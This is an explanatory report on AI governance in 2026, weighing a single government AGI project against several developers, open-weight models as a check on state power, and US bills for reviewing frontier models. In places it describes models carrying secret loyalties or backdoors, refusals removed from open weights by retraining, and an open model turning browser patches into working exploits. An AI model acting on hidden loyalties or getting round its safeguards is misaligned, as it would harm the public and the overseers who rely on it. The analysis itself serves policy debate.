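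| Power to choose executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies that the government took control of in 2008 | Managers who owe him their jobs |
| A "golden share" with a veto over some decisions | U.S. Steel | A bargaining chip in unrelated disputes |
| Contracts that provide much of a company's income | Large defence contractors | A threat that needs no new law |

Officials may not even need to use formal powers. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from 2025, describes a hypothetical scenario in which two officials visit each leading AI developer and ask to follow its progress. They say nothing is official yet and that they hope to keep Congress and the president out of it. A company that agreed would have no government order to challenge in court.

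Soft nationalization is therefore harder to notice than a takeover, and opponents have no single moment to resist it. But it leaves several separate developers, each with its own staff, lawyers and directors. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was still a separate company.

### What one project could do better

Security is the most practical reason to centralise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found developers may be unable to protect their models' weights from a determined foreign state without government help. Guards and counterintelligence officers could protect one site more easily than several. However, the government could give the same help to separate companies, and a single project would put the most valuable models in one place.

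A merger would also end competition among American developers, which gives each of them a reason to cut corners. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers to a rival. The 2025 essay adds that fewer projects mean fewer opportunities for a reckless release, and that governments are usually more patient than companies.

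The same essay warns that a government project could make the race with China more hostile. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious than they should have been. The project also kept going after Germany surrendered, although fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for starting it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who assess China's progress to work separately from those who build the models, so that the assessors have less reason to exaggerate the threat.

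Supporters also argue that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That is an advantage if voters know what the project is doing. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, expects governments that treat AI as a security matter to move research into closed laboratories and favour institutions with security clearances. Voters could still judge the president's general record but would know little about what he asked the models to do.

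For people who expect very fast AI progress, the most important advantage of a single government project is that it would prevent any private company from becoming more powerful than the state, which Cotra fears could happen. Public ownership would give that power to an elected leader instead, but it would not guarantee that the leader would hold the next election when it was due.

### What would disappear

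A president who wants several AI companies to do something improper must persuade or threaten each one, because each has its own board and chief executive. In a single government project, everyone ultimately reports to the president. An engineer who refused an order could appeal only to people whom the president or a presidential appointee could replace.

Rival developers can detect and resist abuse of AI. A company with comparable models can help journalists trace AI-written propaganda and hire engineers who resign from another developer in protest. A single government project might leave no such company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model.

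Secrecy would make it harder for the project's researchers to warn anyone. If the restricted data rules applied to AI, a researcher who discovered that a model had a secret loyalty could go to prison for publishing the evidence. The Manhattan Project's scientists had little influence even through official channels. In 1945 dozens of them signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving Japan a chance to surrender, but Truman did not see the petition before the bombing. Four physicists formally advised the committee that considered the bomb's use, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

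In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, compared having one project with having several. They were unsure whether centralising would improve security or reduce racing, since it would end competition among Western companies but might lead China to speed up. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, which was their main reason for leaning against a single project.

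Their comparison depends on what would happen without a merger. If several developers would have stayed close in capability, merging them would remove the checks they place on each other. If one company was going to leave the others behind anyway, the choice would be between a public monopoly and a private one, and the case against the public one would be much weaker.

### A safety board that the president can dismiss

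Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed safeguards for a central project, based on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time the computing power used in training rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Any technical staff member could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

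The project would also have to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. It would have to make one before training, after the first phase of training, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. A board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. This board could be modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

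Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to an independent panel, and someone else could speak for them if they wanted to stay anonymous. An inspector general could audit the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of each step.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is carefully designed to prevent accidents but leaves concentrated power largely out of scope. The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, and would have as little say as possible over its strategic use. It could approve a reliable model and then have no authority to object if the president asked the model which judges to replace. The plan does prepare for a coup by people inside the project, with emergency shutdowns and military intervention as possible responses, but the troops sent to stop a coup led by the president would be under the president's command.

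The board's independence also became much less secure on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the president can dismiss without cause members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The three permitted grounds for dismissal that the ruling struck down were the same ones Congress wrote into the 1946 act.

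The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of any board that wields executive power from being removed without cause. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI board would have no such tradition. The justices did not fully define executive power, but it is hard to see how a body that approved each step of a government AI project could avoid exercising it.

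Voting rules might survive even where job protection does not. The research service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts. The exact wording would matter a great deal. If the president dismissed two members of a five-member AI board and the other three were loyal to him, those three could still act under a quorum of three, but not under a quorum of four.

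| Rule | What happens after the dismissals |
|---|---|
| The project may proceed unless the board objects | It proceeds |
| Four-fifths of the members present must approve | The three loyalists approve |
| Four members must approve | The project must stop until the Senate confirms a fourth member |

Only the last rule would give a president who wanted the project to continue a reason not to dismiss critics. He could still nominate a fourth member who agreed with him, so the rule would work only if the Senate were willing to reject weak candidates. He could also ignore the law and order the staff to proceed. The rule would then work only if engineers refused, or if the data centres could not run without the board's authorisation.

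The other safeguards are easier to defeat. A president can replace an inspector general with someone more compliant. The members of the panel for dissenting staff would probably come from the project's own auditors, so a loyal head of audit could choose people unlikely to cause trouble.

### Sharing control with Congress, judges or allies

Members of Congress and federal judges could oversee the project better than a board could, because a president cannot dismiss them. A successor to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could receive complete records of how officials used the project's models, including the president's requests. It could publicise abuses and cut off the project's funding.

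Requiring a congressional delegate to approve each use of a model might be unconstitutional, though, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. Requiring a judge's approval would have a clearer legal basis for some uses. Judges already approve search warrants, and Congress could require their permission before the project analysed Americans' private data. But a judge would have no obvious role when a president asked for political advice.

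A president has even less control over foreign partners. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. One precedent is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that 11 countries founded in 1964. The American member started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than its share, so the United States could block them but not make them alone.

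The atomic precedent is less encouraging. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. President Roosevelt did not submit the agreement to the Senate, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the act, later told Winston Churchill that it would not have passed if the senators had seen the agreement.

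A ratified treaty would be harder to ignore, but foreign partners would also need physical control of something essential to the project. If all the chips and model weights were in the United States, a president could expel the other countries and continue without them. If the partners held some of the chips, or part of the key to the weights, a president who broke the agreement would lose much of the system. But this arrangement could also let a foreign leader disable AI that the United States needed for its defence, so most presidents would refuse it even if they had no plan to seize power.

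### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom instead suggested that one or more companies develop AGI within rules set by their host government and sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign citizens and states. Shareholders would have votes and a share of the profits under existing company law, which investors understand. Bostrom thinks this could spread benefits and influence more widely than a national project would, and be easier to set up than a new international body.

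Under this model, shareholders rather than the president would choose the project's directors. A publicly traded company also has to disclose a good deal about its business. Foreign governments that had invested heavily would have a reason to protest if the president tried to take over the company.

The company would still depend on the host country's courts, police and electricity. Private ownership did not stop the Commerce Department from taking Fable 5 offline with a letter. Shareholders might also prefer a profitable agreement with a president to an expensive fight. Bostrom's proposal would make it harder to quietly fill a project with loyalists, but it would offer less protection from a leader who invoked emergency powers.

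### When to merge and when to keep several

The case for a single project holds if one company would otherwise become too strong for any government to restrain, or if separate companies cannot be protected from theft and kept from competing recklessly. It also requires at least one safeguard that a president cannot remove. The case for several projects holds if developers are likely to remain close in capability and the government can improve their security without merging them.

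In intermediate cases, the answer depends on how much a merger would reduce accidents and theft, and how much it would increase the danger from the head of state. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four private projects has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%. If a single government project has a 3% chance, merging lowers this risk by 4.8 percentage points.

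The earlier invented figures for successful seizures of power over ten years were 0.04 for heads of state and 0.005 for company heads. Suppose that a merger removes the danger from company heads, and that a seizure of power is as bad as a catastrophe. The merger is then worthwhile if the figure for heads of state stays below 0.04 + 0.048 + 0.005, or about 0.093.

Exclusive access to the best models might raise a president's chance of a successful power grab from 40% to 70%. With two presidents in ten years, each with an unchanged 5% chance of trying, the expected number of successful power grabs becomes 2 × 5% × 70%, or 0.07, and merging is still better. If the improved odds also raise the chance of trying to 7%, the expected number is 0.098 and merging is worse. People who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about merging because they differ slightly on how tempting the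 project would be to a future president.

A central project might also be harder to reverse than a system of separate companies. Separate companies can merge quickly in an emergency, but a president would have to give up a great deal of power to break up a central project. Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, eight years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but those companies didn't have to recover anything comparable to an AI model or its workforce from the state. This is a reason to keep several developers while their models are similarly capable, unless AI is improving so fast that a government that waited would be too late to catch the leader.

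## Open-weight models as a check on the state

Even in a country with several AI companies, officials can order all of them to cut off the same customer. An open-weight model is harder to take away, because once people have downloaded it, nobody can withdraw their copies or change them remotely. The developer also has no record of their conversations for officials to search. Some writers therefore argue that citizens are safer from their government when many people hold capable AI.

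### The argument for models nobody can recall

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license AI developers and monitor their work. He thought licences would keep powerful models from the general public, but not from groups that could afford to train their own or were willing to steal one through bribery or blackmail. He warned that those groups could become more powerful than any state, and noted that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience. He wanted society to keep the means to defend itself. Howard worried about companies and thieves as much as officials, but his reasoning also applies to a government that issues the licences and exempts itself.

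Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, and to keep control of them decentralised. He first set out this philosophy in 2023 and restates it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). One of his examples, reported by Unchained, is Switzerland, where mountains made it hard for one region to conquer another and so helped local self-government survive. He also favours open-source software built for security.

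Open-weight models fit this philosophy only partly, because they help attackers too. Buterin doesn't think decentralisation is enough to make very advanced AI safe. In 2025 he proposed a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to shut down a single opponent.

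More recent versions of the argument focus on dependence. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people rely on AI services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. In 2026, for example, customers lost access to Fable 5 because of the Commerce Department's letter, whereas an open-weight model on their own computers would have kept working. Outsiders can also examine published weights for a hidden bias or loyalty, though this would not reveal what a government had done to its own copy.

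In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other organisations signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Several of them also have a commercial interest, because they sell or rent the chips that open models run on. Anthropic did not sign, saying it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, object to treating the issue as a choice between a few powerful companies and open models without safety oversight. They want researchers to look for ways to make decentralised development safe.

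### How far open models trail

The protection is worth less if citizens' models are much weaker than the government's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open models and publicly available closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he looked for the first day a closed model had reached its score.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The gap has not closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Ergo at their releases.

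The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so the higher October figure does not show that the lag grew after July.

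These estimates compare models that the public can use, and a government may have access to better ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The US review of new models also gives officials early access to them. If AI progress speeds up, a lag of three months will mean a larger difference in ability.

### The same weights and a thousand times the chips

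Even if citizens have the same model as their government, they will have far fewer chips to run it on. *Kimi K3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for one copy of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same model with further training, so it should need a similar number of chips.

One copy can handle several tasks at once. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) reports that eight slightly older chips served 90 users of a different open model about a quarter of Kimi's size. Assume that each copy of Kimi can handle 20 tasks at a time, and that it takes 10 seconds to read a document and a day to prepare a routine legal case. Assume also that a state has 80,000 suitable chips and a citizens' group has 80.

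| | State | Citizens' group |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 80 |
| Copies of the model | 10,000 | 10 |
| Tasks at once | 200,000 | 200 |
| Time to read a million documents | 50 seconds | About 14 hours |
| Time to prepare 10,000 legal cases | 1 day | 50 days |

The group would probably have to rent its chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour at its discounted "spot" price, so ten copies would cost about $15,000 a day. A national newspaper could pay that for a week during a crisis, but a year would cost about $5.6 million.

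The thousandfold difference in copies matters more for some tasks than others, and it matters little for exposing abuse. If an official leaks a million documents, the group finds the illegal order by the next morning, and the state gains almost nothing from reading the same files in under a minute. The group is limited mainly by whether an official leaks anything. The state could use its extra copies to flood social media with denials, but a court or a congressional committee needs only one authentic document.

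Encryption depends even less on the number of chips. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, so ten extra bits multiply the work by 1,024. That more than cancels the state's thousandfold advantage, as long as the cipher has no flaw that makes guessing unnecessary. But a government is more likely to break into the phone than to guess the key, and with a thousand times as many copies of a model, it can search a thousand times as much software for a way in.

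Whether the group can defend itself legally depends on how many cases it faces. Ten copies are plenty for one lawsuit, because the judge reads the same number of briefs from each side. But if officials open 10,000 tax audits against opposition donors, they use only 5% of the state's capacity for a day, while the group needs 50 days to prepare its replies. Its best strategy would be to bring a test case and ask the court to stop all the audits together, which works only if the courts are still independent and officials obey them.

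Armed resistance depends most on numbers. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battle from the First World War, a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its size. If a state has a thousand times as many drones as its opponents, each of the opponents' drones would have to be a million times as effective to match them. Guerrillas avoid that kind of battle, but they still need weapons, fuel and places to hide, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. But nonviolent campaigns rely partly on defections from the security forces, so they too would become harder if machines replaced soldiers.

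Open-weight models are most useful to citizens while some other check on the state still works. They can help a lawyer, a journalist or an opposition party do more with a small staff, but they would do little for people who had already lost their courts, newspapers and elections.

### What open release gives attackers

A developer that runs its own model can block a dangerous request or close an account, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests for help with offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse, a user could have removed the refusals with further training.

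Attackers already use open-weight models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to closed models. Artex, one of the hacking tools, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

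The NCSC's evidence does not show how many of these attacks would have happened without open models, since illegal resellers supplied some of the attackers. The agency said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because the tools generate so much activity, though that might change. So far, open models seem to have made familiar crimes cheaper and faster.

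Other evidence is more worrying. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders can use the same abilities to repair software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But faster repairs do little for a hospital that installs updates only every few months.

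Some commentators, such as Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argue that it is too late to limit powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions. That is probably true over a year or two, but they overlook the value of a delay. If open-weight models lag six months behind closed ones, banks and software companies have six months to repair the flaws that the newest closed models find.

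The misuse argument is strongest in biology, because nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas a company can rebuild its computers after an attack. If an open model could guide an ordinary person through making a pathogen, the help it gave journalists and lawyers would not outweigh the danger, especially since they could do most of that work with a model that knew little about viruses.

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's later training. The model's score on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The drop is small, and a skilled user could probably restore some of what Moonshot removed. But removing this material hardly reduces the model's usefulness for reading leaked documents or drafting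 a lawsuit. Citizens would mainly lose help with finding government spyware on their own devices.

### Police, data centres and foreign suppliers

A government can't delete every copy of a model, but it can arrest people who use one, and it can seize eight large chips much more easily than a file. A group that rents its chips depends on a cloud company, which officials can order to drop a customer. A home computer is harder to find and seize, but it can run only smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on consumer hardware matched earlier frontier models within a year, so people who rely on home computers have to accept models that lag behind the frontier.

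Banning open models would deter the organisations most useful for checking a government, though determined users would still have them. A newspaper or law firm with a public address and a licence to lose would probably obey. Astral Codex Ten reports that parts of the Trump administration dislike open weights because of competition with China, but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

Officials can also use open models themselves, as DOGE did with Llama 2. If Anthropic's competitors had all joined its refusal in February 2026, the Pentagon could still have downloaded an open model, removed its safeguards and run it on its own chips. That model would have been less capable, but this matters less the closer open models are to the best closed ones. Open release protects citizens against losing access to AI, but it also makes a developer's refusal a weaker check on the government.

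Dependence on Chinese companies is a further problem. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the strongest open models, and Beijing could order them to stop publishing weights. The US government can also constrain them by limiting their access to chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with chips that the United States bars from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Neither government can take back a model people have already downloaded, but without successors it would fall further behind every month.

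Americans who fear their own president may find a Chinese supplier useful, because the White House can't pressure its chief executive by threatening a contract. Chinese users have more reason to worry about the political refusals that Chinese developers build in, but anyone with the weights can reduce those refusals. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress. A hidden backdoor would be much harder to find and remove.

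### Sharing access without publishing everything

Forethought recommends giving several independent institutions access to the strongest models, so that no small group has them to itself. A law could require developers to supply Congress, the courts and government auditors with any model they supply to the executive branch, at the same time and with the same abilities. Congress did something similar for economic expertise in 1974, when, after disputes with President Nixon over spending, it created the Congressional Budget Office so that it would not have to rely on the president's staff for figures.

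Shared access would counter the danger that only the president could get superhuman legal and political advice. Auditors could use the model to search records of how agencies had used AI, and legislators could use it to analyse an emergency decree within minutes. The institutions would need guaranteed computing power on servers that the executive does not control. In the example above, 1% of the state's chips would run 100 copies, ten times as many as the citizens' group has. Shared access would also carry less risk of misuse by strangers than open release, because each institution could screen its users and keep logs.

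Access for Congress would be less useful if the president's party controlled Congress and did not want to investigate. Access for the press would be harder to arrange, because someone has to decide who counts as a journalist. If the White House decided, it could exclude its critics, as it could with the secret list of trusted partners. It would be safer to have an independent press association or a court decide.

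Competition between suppliers counters a different danger, that one company will refuse to serve the opposition or secretly train its models to be loyal to the company's leader. A newspaper that distrusts one developer's answers can check them against another's. But competition also helped the Pentagon replace Anthropic, and it gives little protection if the government sends every company the same order. It also doesn't keep users' conversations private, because each supplier still keeps logs of them.

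Under delayed release, developers sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with a 12-day delay, opening its K3.1 Pro service on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November. If it had waited six months, the model would have been nearly eight months behind the frontier when the weights came out, instead of 64 days. It would still have been good enough for searching documents or answering an audit, and nobody could have withdrawn it afterwards. But it would have been much less help against a president whose advisers were using the newest closed model, so delayed release works best alongside shared access for Congress and the courts.

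A delay helps against misuse only if defenders use the time. It would have prevented few of the attacks that the NCSC described, because the attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. It would help more against the method Epoch AI tested, since browser makers could spend those months shortening the gap between publishing a fix and sending it to users.

An American law could not make Moonshot or Z.ai wait, so it would mainly hold back domestic developers such as Amazon unless other countries agreed to the same delay. The law would also need to specify when the delay ends. A fixed date, with an exception for abilities such as designing pathogens, would leave officials little room to interfere, but if each release needed their approval, they could keep postponing the models that their opponents wanted to use.

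## Bills before the US Congress in 2026: powers and limits

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals that would give the government's review of frontier models a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer, and found that they share a design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for testing advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, under which a federal court would decide whether to block a model. None of the four is law, and they differ a good deal in how much officials could do before anyone outside the executive branch had a say.

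### What officials could inspect and block

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. Trahan revised it in November, without Obernolte's formal backing, so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the July version. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and license private "independent verification organizations". A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier and show it unredacted records at any time. The verifier would assess whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits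 would outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

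Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development, which could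 amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" along with these powers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. This timing is a concern because officials could probably stop a model well before they had finished writing the standards for judging it.

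Anthropic's draft gives officials much less power. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), outside evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. After Politico published the draft in October, Anthropic said it would revise that provision.

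### Six questions for each proposal

The table compares how well the proposals would restrain a president who wanted to misuse them. A dash marks a point that Hashim's two articles leave open.

| Question | FRONTIER (July version) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the president dismiss the regulator at will? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a judge decides whether to block a model |
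| Must officials publish their reasons? | They must state them in each order and send it to Congress | — | — | They must argue their case in court |
| Can a court act quickly? | Yes, once officials have issued an order | — | — | A court must approve before officials can block anything |
| Does Congress get the same information? | It gets every order and two reports a year, but not the verifiers' full records | — | — | — |
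| Do the rules bind the government's own AI? | No | They are aimed at developers | They are aimed at developers | They are aimed at developers |
| Do the powers expire? | Each order does, after 45 or 90 days | A model waits until officials approve it | — | — |

### Regulators whom a president can dismiss

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the House of Representatives, would have the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. Whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them too, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. A president who disliked a test result could therefore have the under secretary responsible for it replaced. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau published weak job figures. He said the numbers were rigged but produced no evidence.

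For most of a century, Congress dealt with this problem by creating independent agencies, each run by a board of commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court unanimously approved this arrangement in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whose policy views differed from his. In March 2025 Trump dismissed another FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, telling her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

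In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court sided with Trump. The ruling probably extends to the agencies that regulate stock markets and nuclear reactors, and it would also weaken a safety board for a central AI project. Goldsmith's point that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy supports the ruling. But because of the ruling, the bills' sponsors could not have solved the problem by making the AI regulator an independent commission.

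Congress can still give decisions or information to people whom the president cannot dismiss. For example, under the July version of FRONTIER, judges can review an emergency order, and Congress receives a copy. State attorneys general can choose to receive reports of safety incidents and can sue developers that break the reporting rules.

The private verifiers are less independent than they look because they need a licence from the under secretary. The bill requires the under secretary to revoke the licence if new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. Because AI changes every few months, an official could claim this about almost any verifier.

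An improper request from the White House might also become known only if an insider reported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### A president who wants to delay a critic's model

Suppose an AI company's chief executive has publicly criticised the president, and the president asks the regulator to delay the company's next model. The model is no more dangerous than rival models, and the company plans to release it on 1 March.

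Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company can go ahead unless the commerce secretary issues an order. The secretary needs some evidence of imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines fairly narrowly. The risk must be that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping with a weapon, by attacking or stealing without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The under secretary may refuse to support such a finding, but the president can have someone more cooperative appointed.

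If the secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March, it expires on 15 April. A final order could then keep the model off the market until 14 July. By then the company would probably have had its hearing and reached a judge, who could ask why the secretary had not restricted equally capable models. Congress would also have the order, and this would help the company more if the president's opponents controlled a committee that could investigate.

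None of this guarantees a quick release. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, and a delay can hurt the company even if it eventually wins. A provisional order alone could last 45 days, more than twice the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. Together, the two orders would last 135 days, while the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by only 93 days in December. If the company ignored the provisional order for its full term, it would risk civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, or $450 million in total, and possibly prosecution.

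Under MONITOR, the company cannot release the model without approval, so the regulator can delay the release by doing nothing. Officials could also ask for another test, and then for more detail about the results, without ever having to declare the model dangerous.

Unless MONITOR sets a deadline or its own procedure, the company would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. But courts often give agencies many months, especially on technical questions, and a frontier model could be out of date before the agency decides. Members of Congress might not hear about the delay unless the company told them, and the company might keep quiet if it expected to need approval for its next model.

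Congress could fix much of this by treating silence as approval. US merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days at first and longer if officials ask for more documents. If the government does not go to court by the end of the wait, the companies can normally merge. A similar rule for AI would make officials defend a delay before a judge.

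Anthropic's draft would protect the critic best, because the president would have to persuade a judge before the model was blocked at all.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

None of these protections would stop the same president from using AI against opponents. The July version of FRONTIER excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion has a sensible purpose, since the regulator should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. But the executive is usually the first to judge whether its own conduct is lawful, as it would have been under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. The definition would also miss a bloodless power grab, because it counts only deaths, injuries and damage to property.

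In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended safeguards for governments' use of AI. They say AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that governments should write those requirements into contracts. They also say that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that the armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They want several independent groups to test whether systems follow these rules, auditors to search the models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and legislatures to have their own technical experts.

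The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to protect model weights from unauthorised modification and pay for a yearly audit. Any frontier developer would have to report an unauthorised modification to the under secretary. These rules would cover an employee who secretly trained a model to be loyal to someone, but probably not a change the company made at the president's request, because the company would have authorised it.

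SAFE AI's government evaluators might notice a hidden loyalty in a model, but they would work for the executive branch. The bill's liability rule covers unintended actions, so it probably would not apply to a model that carried out an official's unlawful order as intended. The summary of the July FRONTIER bill includes no rule against partisan use or about who commands military AI, and Hashim and colleagues mention no such rules in MONITOR or SAFE AI.

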